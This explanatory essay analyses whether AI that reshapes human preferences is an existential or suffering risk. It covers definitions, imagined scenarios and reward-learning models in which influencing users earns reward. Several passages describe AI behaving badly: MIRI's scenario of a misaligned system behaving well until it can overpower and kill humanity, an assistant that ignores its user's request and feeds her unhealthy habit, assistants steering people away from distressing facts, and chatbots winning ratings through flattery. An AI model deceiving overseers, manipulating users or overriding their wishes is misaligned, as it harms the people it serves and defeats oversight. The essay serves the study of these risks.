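# Suffering risks from AI that shapes human preferences, compared with human extinction

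## Ways an AI future could go badly without killing everyone

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most writing on existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is about extinction. Less of it covers futures in which people survive, perhaps in great comfort, but no longer direct their own lives because engaging and helpful AI systems have changed what they want. People often fail to separate two claims about such futures. The first is that the change would be a permanent loss. The second is that it would be a suffering risk, or s-risk. *S-risks*, a 2017 talk from the Foundational Research Institute, defines this as a risk of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". The two claims need different evidence, and a person can accept the first and reject the second.

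### Existential risk beyond extinction

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which calls a risk existential if the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An outcome can meet the second condition and still leave the planet full of people.

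Bostrom sorted risks by how many people a disaster reaches and how badly it harms each of them. An existential risk is global in reach and "terminal" in intensity, meaning that its victims permanently lose most of their chance to live "the sort of life they aspire to". Death is terminal in this sense, but so is a life sentence in prison for one person, or permanent enslavement for a people. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but would not qualify as an existential risk, because humanity could recover from it.

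Bostrom's phrase about aspirations assumes that they don't change, as when a prisoner still wants to leave. If whatever confines people also changes what they aspire to, they may end up with exactly the life they want, and on a literal reading of his test they have lost nothing. Bostrom did not read it so literally, since one of his examples from 2002 is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel about a stable world state that conditions and drugs its citizens into liking their lives.

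A decade later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, observed that most discussion still dealt only with extinction, and added three other classes. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest control over nature that is feasible. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches technological maturity in a good state, but things later go permanently wrong. Preference shaping fits best under the third class, flawed realization, in which humanity reaches technological maturity but the future contains only a small part of the value it could have, and nobody can feasibly fix this.

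Bostrom allows that a bad future could contain vast numbers of very happy minds but lack some other crucial ingredient. He also imagines a fully reliable genie who offers humanity any future it likes, and points out that humanity might pick a terrible one because it seemed the best available at the time. People whose tastes a machine has already altered are in a worse position, since those altered tastes would guide their choice. Bostrom therefore lists uncorrupted values and preferences, along with better knowledge and better coordination, among the things humanity should have when it reaches maturity.

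The drawback of the wide definition is that, unlike extinction, it can't be applied on facts alone. Whether a future is badly flawed depends on what makes a future good, and Bostrom concedes that this part of the concept is a value judgment.

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) uses a simpler scheme, sorting existential catastrophes by the kind of world that becomes permanent: one without humans (extinction), one without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or one with civilization intact but in a terrible form of little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, Ord illustrated collapse with survivors of environmental ruin who remain foragers forever, and dystopia with "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

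Toby Ord divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, according to the dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants it. In the entry's example, taken from the blogger Scott Alexander, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates this system, but it continues because no one can safely be the first to stop. In a desired dystopia, most people want the system.

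If AI made a whole population content and dependent, those people would live in a desired dystopia, though moral theories disagree about whether it would be a dystopia at all. The theories disagree most about futures in which no one is in pain. According to the same entry, a world that stays forever at the living standard of today's luckiest people might be a dystopia to a classical utilitarian, because much more happiness was possible. A world of busy, intelligent machines with no consciousness anywhere would be a catastrophe on many theories, but perhaps not on one focused mainly on suffering, because nobody in it suffers.

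### Sudden takeover and slow dependence

Most discussion of AI and extinction is about a sudden takeover. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to work on superhuman AI, describes this scenario in full. In its scenario, companies build a system that is far better than people at everything that matters, including science and war. Training adjusts the system's behaviour but gives developers little control over its goals, so it ends up misaligned, with goals that nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and control, so the system competes with humans for both. It behaves well until it can defeat humanity decisively. It then kills everyone, either to prevent people from building a rival system or because its industry leaves the planet too hot and polluted to live on. The system does not need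 to be malicious for this to happen. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not act soon. Many experts disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers find extinction plausible and others find it implausible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance at roughly 3% this century.

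Bengio and colleagues call this kind of event an active loss of control. They distinguish it from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any conflict. A related term is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces them.

The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that the slow version, which it calls "domestication", is more likely. This is partly because a system clever enough to seek its own survival would see that it needs people to pay server bills and stop squirrels from chewing through the cables. That is a weak argument against MIRI, which expects a superintelligence to build its own infrastructure and compares humans to horses after the arrival of the car. The essay's argument about roads is better. American highways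 cut through neighbourhoods and destroyed communities, yet so many people now depend on them that they are hard to remove even when federal money is available. People could come to depend on a useful AI in the same way, even if it wasn't scheming against them.

"Loss of human agency and autonomy" was one of 24 AI risks that Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate in late 2025. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years above 5% for every risk, even with practical countermeasures in place. Catastrophic harm here meant something like a million deaths, a hundred billion dollars of damage or civilization-scale harm to things such as democratic norms, and harm on that scale could still pass within a decade. Bengio and colleagues call it "highly speculative" that many small losses of individual autonomy could add up to a change in society as a whole, and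 they say that methods to measure such effects are lacking.

### Preferences, autonomy and engagement

A preference is a tendency to choose or welcome one thing over another. Values are more settled preferences, which people would defend with reasons. Preference shaping happens when an AI system changes what a person wants or values, whether or not anyone intended it. A music service that plays jazz to a listener who loves jazz is satisfying a preference. If after two years of its playlists the listener can no longer sit through a piece longer than three minutes, the service has also changed what they want. Such changes need not be bad. For example, an AI tutor shapes preferences when it gives a bored child a love of geometry.

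Autonomy is the capacity to direct one's life by motives one would endorse on reflection, without external control. Bengio and colleagues divide it into authenticity and agency, both supported by competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own and do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. A gambler who wants to quit and cannot has an authentic wish but too little self-regulation to carry it out. Someone whose chatbot has flattered them into a cause they would once have despised may pursue it with great skill, but it is doubtful that their motive is authentic. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for interactions between people and AI, which makes any measurement of its loss harder to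 interpret.

Engagement is how much and how often people use a product. Companies measure it by clicks, time spent or return visits, and often train their systems to increase it. These measures don't capture how people feel about using the product, so a delighted user and one who feels trapped can produce the same numbers.

Lock-in is a state of the world that lasts for a very long time, possibly forever. A bad future is an existential catastrophe, rather than just a bad century, if it is locked in.

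### Three futures of one town

The following three cases are imaginary. All of them take place in the same town, two generations from now.

In the contented case, every resident has an AI assistant from infancy. It finds them work they enjoy, settles their quarrels and gives them good advice on whom to marry. The council meets once a year and approves what the assistants propose. Nobody alive could run the waterworks unaided, argue against a proposal or plan a month. When a storm once cut the network for nine days, people waited at home, and afterwards they voted to bury the cable deeper. When visitors ask whether they would like to live as their grandparents did, residents say no and mean it.

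The compulsive case has the same waterworks and the same cable, but the company behind the assistants trained them to maximise return visits. Residents wake three or four times a night to check in, which brings a few minutes of relief. Most of them say, when asked, that they hate it and envy the dead who never had it. Every month a few try to stop, but they are back within a week, partly because they depend on the assistant for wages, medicine and contact with friends, and because craving the assistant feels worse than using it. Over a lifetime, the residents' misery outweighs their enjoyment.

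In the indifferent case, the residents are also happy. Their comforts, like those of thousands of other towns, depend on enormous numbers of digital minds, which run on computers and might be conscious. In this story they are conscious, and most are in agony. Children learn this at school. But for fifty years the assistants have steered conversation away from distressing subjects, because distressed people log off. As a result, the residents have come not to mind the suffering, and no one campaigns to stop it.

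A real future would probably mix all three cases, but they differ in who suffers. The contented town has hardly any suffering, so anyone who calls it a catastrophe must identify something else that has been lost. In the compulsive town the residents suffer, and the total depends on how many people are affected and for how long. In the indifferent case the suffering falls on beings that existing risk surveys barely address. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel about harm to AI systems, but none of the ten kinds of harm on their severity scale covered it directly, and experts struggled to adapt the human rights column.

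### The argument in five premises

The argument that preference shaping could end in an s-risk runs as follows.

1. Training and commerce can reward AI systems for changing what people want.
2. AI systems do change what people want, on a large scale.
3. The resulting loss of autonomy is a serious harm, even to people who do not object.
4. The loss becomes permanent.
5. It brings about suffering on an astronomical scale.

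The first premise comes from machine learning and the economics of online products, the second from psychology and the study of how people use computers, and the third from moral philosophy. The fourth comes from work on lock-in and gradual disempowerment, and the fifth from work on s-risks. The Mercatus Center essay combines some of these premises by describing a dependence that spreads because AI is useful and then becomes hard to remove, but it makes no claim of vast suffering. It also calls "dependency" subjective, which is an early form of the objection to premise 3.

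Premises 1 to 4 support the conclusion that humanity has suffered a permanent loss. To be existential in Bostrom's sense, that loss must also be drastic, so the argument depends heavily on premise 3, because a mild harm that lasts forever is still mild at any given time. An s-risk follows only if premise 5 is also true, and the other premises don't imply it. In the contented case, the first four premises can all be true while the fifth is false. The compulsive case does involve suffering, but whether there is enough to count as an s-risk depends on the numbers involved. In the indifferent case, the loss of autonomy directly hurts hardly anyone, but it removes the people who would have objected.

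Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first four premises has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance of a permanent loss is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If premise 5 has a 5% chance of being true given the other four, the chance of an s-risk by this route is about 2%. With any figures, an s-risk by this route can't be more probable than the permanent loss it depends on.

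## What counts as a suffering risk

Premise 5 is a claim about the amount of suffering, so judging it requires a threshold for what counts as a suffering risk. Researchers have proposed several thresholds, which differ mostly in whether they compare the suffering with all suffering in history, present-day suffering, or the suffering one should expect in the future anyway. The compulsive case can meet one of these thresholds and fall short of another by a factor of a million.

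### Competing definitions

The phrase "cosmically significant amounts" comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an article by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who credit the essayist Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term s-risk in 2013. (The Foundational Research Institute is the same organisation under an earlier name.) By "significant" they mean large compared with expected future suffering. This is an average over possible futures, with each future weighted by its probability. If future 1 has probability p₁ and contains an amount of suffering S₁, and so on, then

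expected suffering = p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + p₃S₃ + …

An event poses an s-risk if the suffering it would cause is significant compared with the expected amount of "action-relevant" suffering. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines action-relevant suffering as suffering that intelligent life from Earth may have some control over. The Center on Long-Term Risk doesn't specify how large a share is enough.

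In an older summary of the article, Althaus and Gloor wrote of "astronomical quantities of suffering", which suggests an absolute amount. By that measure, a big enough future could count as an s-risk even if everyone in it were happy. A galaxy full of happy people who each have one toothache in their lives might contain more pain than the whole of human history, yet hardly anyone would want to prevent that future. The relative measure avoids this result, but its threshold rises with the amount of suffering a forecaster expects, so a more pessimistic forecaster recognises fewer s-risks. Someone who expects humanity to stay on one planet might call ten billion miserable people an s-risk, while someone who expects trillions of minds to suffer around other stars would consider ten billion too few to qualify.

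The Foundational Research Institute's 2017 talk counts an outcome as an s-risk only if it involves "severe suffering on a cosmic scale" and the total is vastly greater than all the suffering in Earth's history. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) gives almost the same definition. The word "severe" excludes minor pains. Earth's history includes the suffering of animals, so the threshold is very high. A more recent textbook chapter, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), lowers it without comment to suffering that could vastly exceed all suffering in human history.

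In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) says that an s-risk must involve suffering that exceeds current suffering by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He notes in a footnote that factory farming is therefore too small to be an s-risk.

DiGiovanni accepts the definition based on expected suffering, but also describes s-risks as cases in which "large numbers of future beings undergo intense involuntary suffering". In a footnote, DiGiovanni explains that involuntariness isn't essential to the definition, and that the article concentrates on involuntary suffering because the claim that all of it is bad is less controversial. The compulsive case can therefore count as an s-risk even though nobody forces its residents to use the assistant. It is also hard to call their suffering voluntary when they try to stop every month and fail.

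All of these definitions are about events or outcomes, but they don't exclude a slow process like preference shaping. DiGiovanni's example of a single event that plausibly caused a large share of all past suffering is the rise of factory farming, which took decades.

### Scope and severity

The Foundational Research Institute explains its definition by mapping risks on Bostrom's two dimensions, with scope (how many are affected) on the vertical axis and severity (how badly) on the horizontal. A fatal car crash is low on the map because it affects few people, and fairly far to the right because it kills. Lifelong torture without hope of escape is just as low but further to the right because it is more severe. Human extinction is high on the map because it affects every future generation and removes everything valuable.

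S-risks rank highest in both scope and severity. Their scope can extend beyond humanity to all sentient life in the universe, and they involve things that are bad in themselves as well as the loss of everything good. According to the talk, s-risks are roughly as severe as factory farming, where a hen in a battery cage may have a life so bad that it would have been better not to create her, but they are larger in scope.

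Sotala and Gloor label the columns "endurable", "terminal" and "hellish", and point out that the hellish column in Bostrom's 2013 chart was empty. To show that some conditions are worse than death, they cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom said they would rather die than be incontinent, live on a feeding tube or be unable to get out of bed. But the patients were imagining these conditions, and people often adapt to illness better than they expect. Better evidence is that some people living with terrible conditions choose euthanasia where it is legal.

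It is unclear how severe the suffering is in the compulsive case. The residents envy the dead, which suggests extreme suffering, but their misery is described only as outweighing their enjoyment over a lifetime, which could also be true of a life that is slightly bad throughout. The historical definition requires severe suffering, so it would exclude a world of people who are slightly worse off than if they had never lived, however many of them there were. The definition based on expected suffering doesn't require a minimum severity.

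Sotala and Gloor also describe three kinds of suffering outcome. In a net suffering outcome, at some point more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same is true of everyone who will ever live. In an astronomical suffering outcome, perhaps only a small fraction of people suffer, but the population is so large that their total suffering far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. If all of humanity lived as in the compulsive case, that would be a net suffering outcome from the first day. The definition depends on the proportion of unhappy lives and not on their number, so an island of a hundred people would also qualify if fifty-one of them had mostly unhappy lives.

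S-risks and existential risks overlap, but neither category contains the other. The Foundational Research Institute presents s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, but qualifies this with the example of a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard that universe as humanity's full potential, and so see no existential catastrophe. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones, a ratio of one to ten billion. The number of victims makes this an s-risk, but the event barely reduces the value of the future as most people would count it.

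### Accident, malice and nature

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about.

An incidental s-risk is a side effect of efficiently pursuing some other goal. Animals evolved to learn from pain, so developers might find that advanced AI systems also learn faster from negative signals, and might run huge numbers of these systems without knowing or caring that they suffer. An agential s-risk comes from someone who wants to cause harm, such as a sadistic dictator with very powerful technology. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. For example, wild animals might be starving and eating one another on a great many planets. If humans carried the wildlife there, Baumann would call the risk incidental. He finds natural s-risks the least worrying of the three, because we have seen no sign of life elsewhere.

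Both the compulsive and the indifferent case would be incidental. In the compulsive case, the company wants return visits and the misery is a by-product. Baumann's category applies whether the company's managers are indifferent to the suffering or would prefer to avoid it but are unwilling to make the sacrifices needed. In the indifferent case, the residents want comfort, and the digital minds suffer to provide it.

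### Fates worse than death and lives without purpose

"Hyperexistential risk" has a different threshold from s-risk. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky applies the term to any AI whose effects would be worse than if it quickly killed everyone and filled the universe with paperclips. If engineers gave a system a complete description of human values and told it to maximise them, a single flipped sign would make it minimise them instead, and it would have exact information about what people dread most. Yudkowsky therefore recommends that early systems contain no such description.

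The comparison here is with death, so an outcome can qualify without involving an unprecedented amount of suffering. Ten billion people living for a century in conditions worse than death would be a hyperexistential catastrophe. The compulsive case could qualify immediately, if its residents are right to envy the dead.

It is less clear whether every s-risk is hyperexistential. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, the entry *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, edited by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, suggests that arguably they all are, because a universe filled with severe suffering would probably be worse than death. That is true of a universe with nothing else in it, but anyone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight would much prefer the future with 10³⁵ happy beings to extinction.

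The same entry has a table that sorts existential risks by whether they involve extinction and whether they involve immense suffering. A misaligned AI might kill everyone and then simulate many suffering alien civilizations, which would involve both, or it might only kill everyone. It might let humans live and fill the universe with suffering, or it might keep humans as "pets", limiting their growth without causing immense suffering. In the table, ignoranceprior and colleagues count the "pets" case as an existential risk but not an s-risk, and the contented case belongs in the same cell.

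In *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy define i-risks as futures in which AI takes away the activities that gave people satisfaction and meaning. They treat these as a separate level of risk alongside x-risks and s-risks. The "i" stands for *ikigai*, a Japanese word for a reason or purpose to live. In Ikigai Tribe's podcast episode *The Impact of AI on Ikigai With Dr. Soenke Ziesche*, Ziesche said he came up with the term because something would still be missing if people survived and did not suffer but had no purpose. Grey and Segerie describe people in such futures as safe and comfortable but "existentially adrift".

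I-risk is about losing meaning, and someone can lose their autonomy without noticing any loss of meaning, so the term doesn't fit the contented case well. The residents in that case have plenty of purpose but lack the ability to choose a different one. Their assistants find them work they enjoy, which is already something like the remedy Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose for i-risk. They want AI systems to work out a suitable purpose for each person from large amounts of data, build a virtual world in which to pursue it, adjust the activity to make it more satisfying, and praise the person for how they are doing.

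### How large the compulsive case would have to be

To apply the definitions, suppose the whole world lives as in the compulsive case, with ten billion people. That is slightly more than the 9.75 billion projected for 2050 in the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*

10 billion people × 100 years = 1 trillion person-years
10 billion people × 1,000 years = 10 trillion person-years

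*The scope of human experience* (Fabiano and Clare, 2023) estimates that all the humans who have ever lived have together lived about 3.7 trillion years. It divides history into twelve periods and multiplies the births in each by life expectancy at the time. For example, about 46 billion people were born between 8000 BC and AD 1, and they lived 26.3 years on average, for a total of 1.2 trillion years. A much lower life expectancy in prehistory, which the paper considers implausible, would reduce the overall total to 2.5 trillion.

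A century in the compulsive case therefore contains about 27% as much human experience as all of history so far, and a millennium contains 2.7 times as much. The two totals are equal after 370 years. This comparison overstates past misery because it counts every year anyone has lived as a year of misery. If one in ten of those years was as bad as a year in the compulsive case, the residents would match the misery of human history in 37 years.

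But an s-risk must vastly exceed the benchmark, and none of these authors gives a number for "vastly". If it means a thousand times, the compulsive case must last 37,000 years, assuming a tenth of past human life was miserable, or 370,000 years, assuming all of it was. Both are shorter than the 800,000 years that Our World in Data uses for a future in which humans last as long as a typical mammalian species.

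Comparison with farmed animals raises the threshold for an s-risk much further. DiGiovanni reports that meat producers have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, rising to about 70 billion by 2020, not counting fish. If the average farmed animal lives for four months, about 23 billion are alive at any time, more than twice the ten billion people in the compulsive world. Baumann holds that farming on this scale falls several orders of magnitude short of an s-risk. If "several" means three, an s-risk would require about 23 trillion sufferers at any one time, the population of 2,300 compulsive worlds.

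Greater severity could make up for some of this. A person who lies awake longing to be free of a machine may suffer more than a chicken does. If each resident's misery counts as much as that of a hundred farmed animals, 23 Earths are enough. A single Earth would qualify only if each resident counted for 2,300 animals. How long the suffering lasts makes no difference on this reading, which compares the amount of suffering at one time.

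Wild animals make up the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth, as Baumann notes, so farms are not the main source of animal suffering either. If, for illustration, 100 billion wild animals had been suffering at any given time for the past 100 million years, the total would be 10¹⁹ animal-years. Counting each human and animal equally, ten billion people would have to suffer for a billion years to match that. The historical definition, read literally, requires an s-risk to vastly exceed this total, so an addiction confined to the human population of one planet would not qualify on any timescale worth discussing, unless human misery counts for enormously more than animal misery.

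The result is very different if the suffering spreads beyond Earth. Sotala and Gloor cite a published estimate that one star could support 10²⁵ minds. If that many digital minds were as miserable as the residents in the compulsive case, their suffering would exceed a thousand times the total for all human experience in about a hundredth of a second, and a thousand times the hypothetical total for wild animals in under nine hours. For anyone who accepts such estimates, the choice of historical benchmark makes almost no difference. The scale of the suffering depends on whether the compulsion stays with human beings or spreads to minds that can be copied.

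The same possibility makes the compulsive case less likely to count as a suffering risk under the Center on Long-Term Risk's definition. One forecaster might expect humanity to remain on Earth for those 800,000 years. Our World in Data's base case is about 100 trillion births, or 7.3 × 10¹⁵ years of life at today's life expectancy. If 1% of these years involve severe suffering, expected future suffering is 7.3 × 10¹³ years. A compulsive millennium would be about 14% of that, which is surely significant.

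If the forecaster also believes there is a 1% chance that a single star will support 10²⁵ minds for a million years, with one mind in a trillion suffering, expected future suffering rises by 10¹⁷ years. The compulsive millennium then accounts for about one ten-thousandth of the total, although nothing about its residents has changed.

### Verdicts on the three cases

The table uses a factor of a thousand for both "vastly" and "several orders of magnitude", and counts every miserable year equally, whatever kind of mind experiences it.

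| Definition | Contented case | Compulsive case | Indifferent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant share of expected future suffering (Center on Long-Term Risk) | Fails | Passes within centuries if humanity stays on Earth; fails if one gives real weight to suffering in space | Passes if the digital minds account for much of the suffering one expects |
| Severe, and vastly more than all suffering on Earth so far (Foundational Research Institute; Sotala and Gloor) | Fails | Fails on one planet; passes if it spreads to digital minds around a star | Passes if the digital minds outnumber people enormously |
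| Vastly more than all suffering in human history (Grey and Segerie) | Fails | Passes after 37,000 to 370,000 years | Passes with 37 trillion minds over a century, or fewer |
| Several orders of magnitude above current suffering (Baumann) | Fails | Fails on one planet | Passes with at least 23 trillion minds |
| Intense involuntary suffering in large numbers (DiGiovanni's phrase, taken alone) | Fails | Passes if the misery is intense | Passes |

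The 37 trillion digital minds in the indifferent case are easier to reach than they look. With ten billion people alive, that is 3,700 for each person, and a rich society might run that many without thinking about it. Digital minds could also run faster than people. The Foundational Research Institute illustrates this with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a woman's digital copy refuses to work as a household servant. The operator speeds up her time so that she lives through months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. If the minds in the indifferent case ran a thousand times faster than their owners, fewer than four per person would produce as much suffering.

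The indifferent case is therefore by far the best candidate for an s-risk. The compulsive case would be among the worst things ever to happen to human beings, but under most definitions it would be too small to count as an s-risk unless it lasted for tens of thousands of years or spread beyond Earth.

The reason the contented case isn't an s-risk is different, and it would still apply with a larger population or a longer duration. The residents suffer from toothaches and bereavements, but they would have had those anyway, and an s-risk is a risk of events that cause suffering.

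### Counting lost autonomy as suffering

The contented case could count as a suffering risk if loss of autonomy is a kind of suffering. Ordinary English gives this some support. A woman whose accountant steals from her has suffered a loss, even if she never finds out and dies happy. Perhaps the contented residents are likewise suffering the loss of their capacity to run their own lives. Futures like theirs also get much less attention than extinction, and a well-known label might help draw attention to them.

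The argument from English relies on two senses of the word "suffering". The definitions of s-risk use the sense in which suffering feels bad. Sotala and Gloor do mention that, under moral theories based on rights, enormous suffering with no means of escape could violate a right to meaningful autonomy. But in that case the lost autonomy is a further wrong done to someone already in agony.

Stretching the term to cover a loss of autonomy that people don't mind would also lose its main advantage, which is that people with very different ethics can work together to prevent s-risks. They can do this because, according to the Foundational Research Institute, all plausible value systems agree that suffering is undesirable, other things being equal. There is no such agreement about whether that loss of autonomy is a harm.

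Some of the people most worried about s-risks might even approve of the contented case. Sotala and Gloor describe a view, with roots in Buddhism and Epicureanism, that happiness is the absence of suffering. On this view, pleasure is good only because it stops us from craving things, so a contented person who craves nothing doesn't need it. Residents who never want anything their assistants don't provide would then be about as well off as anyone can be.

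Counting lost autonomy as suffering would raise the historical benchmark as well as the future total, because so many people in the past lacked autonomy. Fabiano and Clare estimate, with great uncertainty, that nearly a quarter of all the years humans have lived were spent in slavery. Those years would count in full towards the benchmark, including any that were not otherwise miserable. It is simpler to keep the ordinary meaning of "suffering" and ask whether contented people's loss of autonomy is permanent and drastic, which would make it an existential catastrophe even if nobody suffered.

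## Why AI systems can be rewarded for changing what people want

Premise 1 is that ordinary training and commercial aims can reward AI systems for changing what people want, even when nobody intends the change. In both the compulsive and the indifferent case, nobody set out to change what the residents wanted.

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A video recommender might receive 1 when someone clicks and 0 when they don't. For chatbots, developers often pay people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its predictions to reward the chatbot. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

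Both methods usually treat a person's preferences as fixed. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that developers learn preferences from data gathered at one time, although a novice's preferences change as they gain expertise. Such changes make a system less accurate, but it is a bigger problem if the system can change people's preferences, because it can then earn reward either by giving people what they want or by making them easier to satisfy.

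*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it gets more reward for soothing her worries about health than for encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore ignores her request and supports her fast-food habit. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

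### A model in which preferences move

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that puts a number on each such move. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ, and a separate reward function for each value of θ. At each step:

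- the world is in state s and the person is in cognitive state θ;
- the AI takes an action a;
- the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a);
- a person in cognitive state θ scores the move as Rθ(s, a, s′).

The AI's action can therefore change the person as well as the world, and two versions of the same person can score the same event differently.

The model is broader than preference shaping because θ covers everything that affects the scores, including beliefs, moods and hunger. Someone who refuses a second breakfast because they are full has not changed their values. Carroll and colleagues agree that being full should generally not count as a change in reward, but they doubt that anyone can cleanly separate preferences from the other things that affect people's ratings.

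Here, an AI's policy, or rule for choosing actions, influences a person if it changes the probable course of their cognitive states from what it would have been had the AI always done nothing. A training objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best on it influences the person, even if nobody intends this. For example, an objective that rewards only random actions would create such an incentive if random actions happened to change people.

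### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The two versions of Bob score the AI's actions like this:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
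| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose that whichever Bob exists at a given step supplies the score for that step, and that Bob starts in his original state. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories every time, it earns:

1 step: −100, against 10 for doing nothing
2 steps: −100 + 100 = 0, against 20 for doing nothing
3 steps: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, against 30 for doing nothing

The first act of influence scores −100 because the original Bob still evaluates it, but each later one scores 100 because Bob has become a believer. Influencing Bob gives a higher total score from the third step, and the lead grows by 90 with each further step. If the system's horizon, the number of steps it takes into account, is longer than two, the highest-scoring policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one.

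No policy is best for both original Bob and influenced Bob. Suppose each scored every step of a ten-step run, including steps when Bob has the other's preferences. Original Bob would give constant inaction 100 and constant influence −1,000. Influenced Bob would give constant inaction −1,000 and constant influence 1,000.

One objection is that if original Bob dreads spending years as a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first step at −10,000, which would protect him for about a hundred steps. Carroll and colleagues reply that if original Bob may raise his penalty to get his way, influenced Bob may raise his rewards for the same reason, and each could keep raising his numbers forever. This is a fair reply about the numbers, but the objection also points to a gap in the model. Bob might object to being changed, apart from what he is shown on any particular day, and the reward functions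 can express this only indirectly because they score actions and their effects on the outside world. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future models let people score the change itself.

The numbers alone also cannot show whether the influence is bad. In another of their examples, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise while she lies on the couch scrolling through bad news. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Energised Diana scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, and no formula that uses only the numbers can recommend both. Someone has to decide which version of a person has authority, which is a question for premise 3.

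### Three ways of keeping score

Developers who assume fixed preferences make this decision without noticing, because their training methods must take scores from some version of the person. Here, θ₀ is the person's initial cognitive state, θₜ is their state at step t, and θₙ is their state after the last step. The table shows three objectives and the reward each gives the AI over ten steps with Bob, who again starts in his original state.

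| Objective | Sum over all steps of | Never influencing Bob | Always influencing Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | 100 | 800 |
| Final reward | Rθₙ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Initial reward | Rθ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | 100 | −1,000 |

Recommenders that companies train for engagement come closest to real-time reward, since a click reflects the person's state at the moment of clicking. Although the person living through each moment is the one who scores it, the AI can still be rewarded for doing what no version of that person wants. Suppose someone in their usual state scores the AI's inaction at 5 and its influence at 0, and once influenced scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions would rather the AI did nothing. Ten steps of inaction earn 50. Nine steps of influence followed by one of inaction earn 0, then 20 eight times, then 25, for a total of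 185. The AI earns more by influencing the person because the influenced person scores everything higher. Real-time reward treats scores from different selves as comparable, an assumption that philosophers and economists dispute.

The objective in the compulsive case is cruder still, because the company counts visits and never asks residents to score them.

RLHF loosely resembles final reward because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Under final reward, the AI can gain by influencing Bob even when the horizon is a single step. It shows him one conspiracy theory, he becomes a believer, and in hindsight he gives that action a reward of 100, instead of the 10 the AI would get for doing nothing. A chatbot can similarly earn a good rating through flattery, an air of authority or a convenient omission. Carroll and colleagues also compare RLHF to short-horizon training, since a rater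 usually judges one response, and all their comparisons rest on simplifications. Still, an assistant that shaped the contented residents would score very well on final reward, because by the end they approve of everything it has done.

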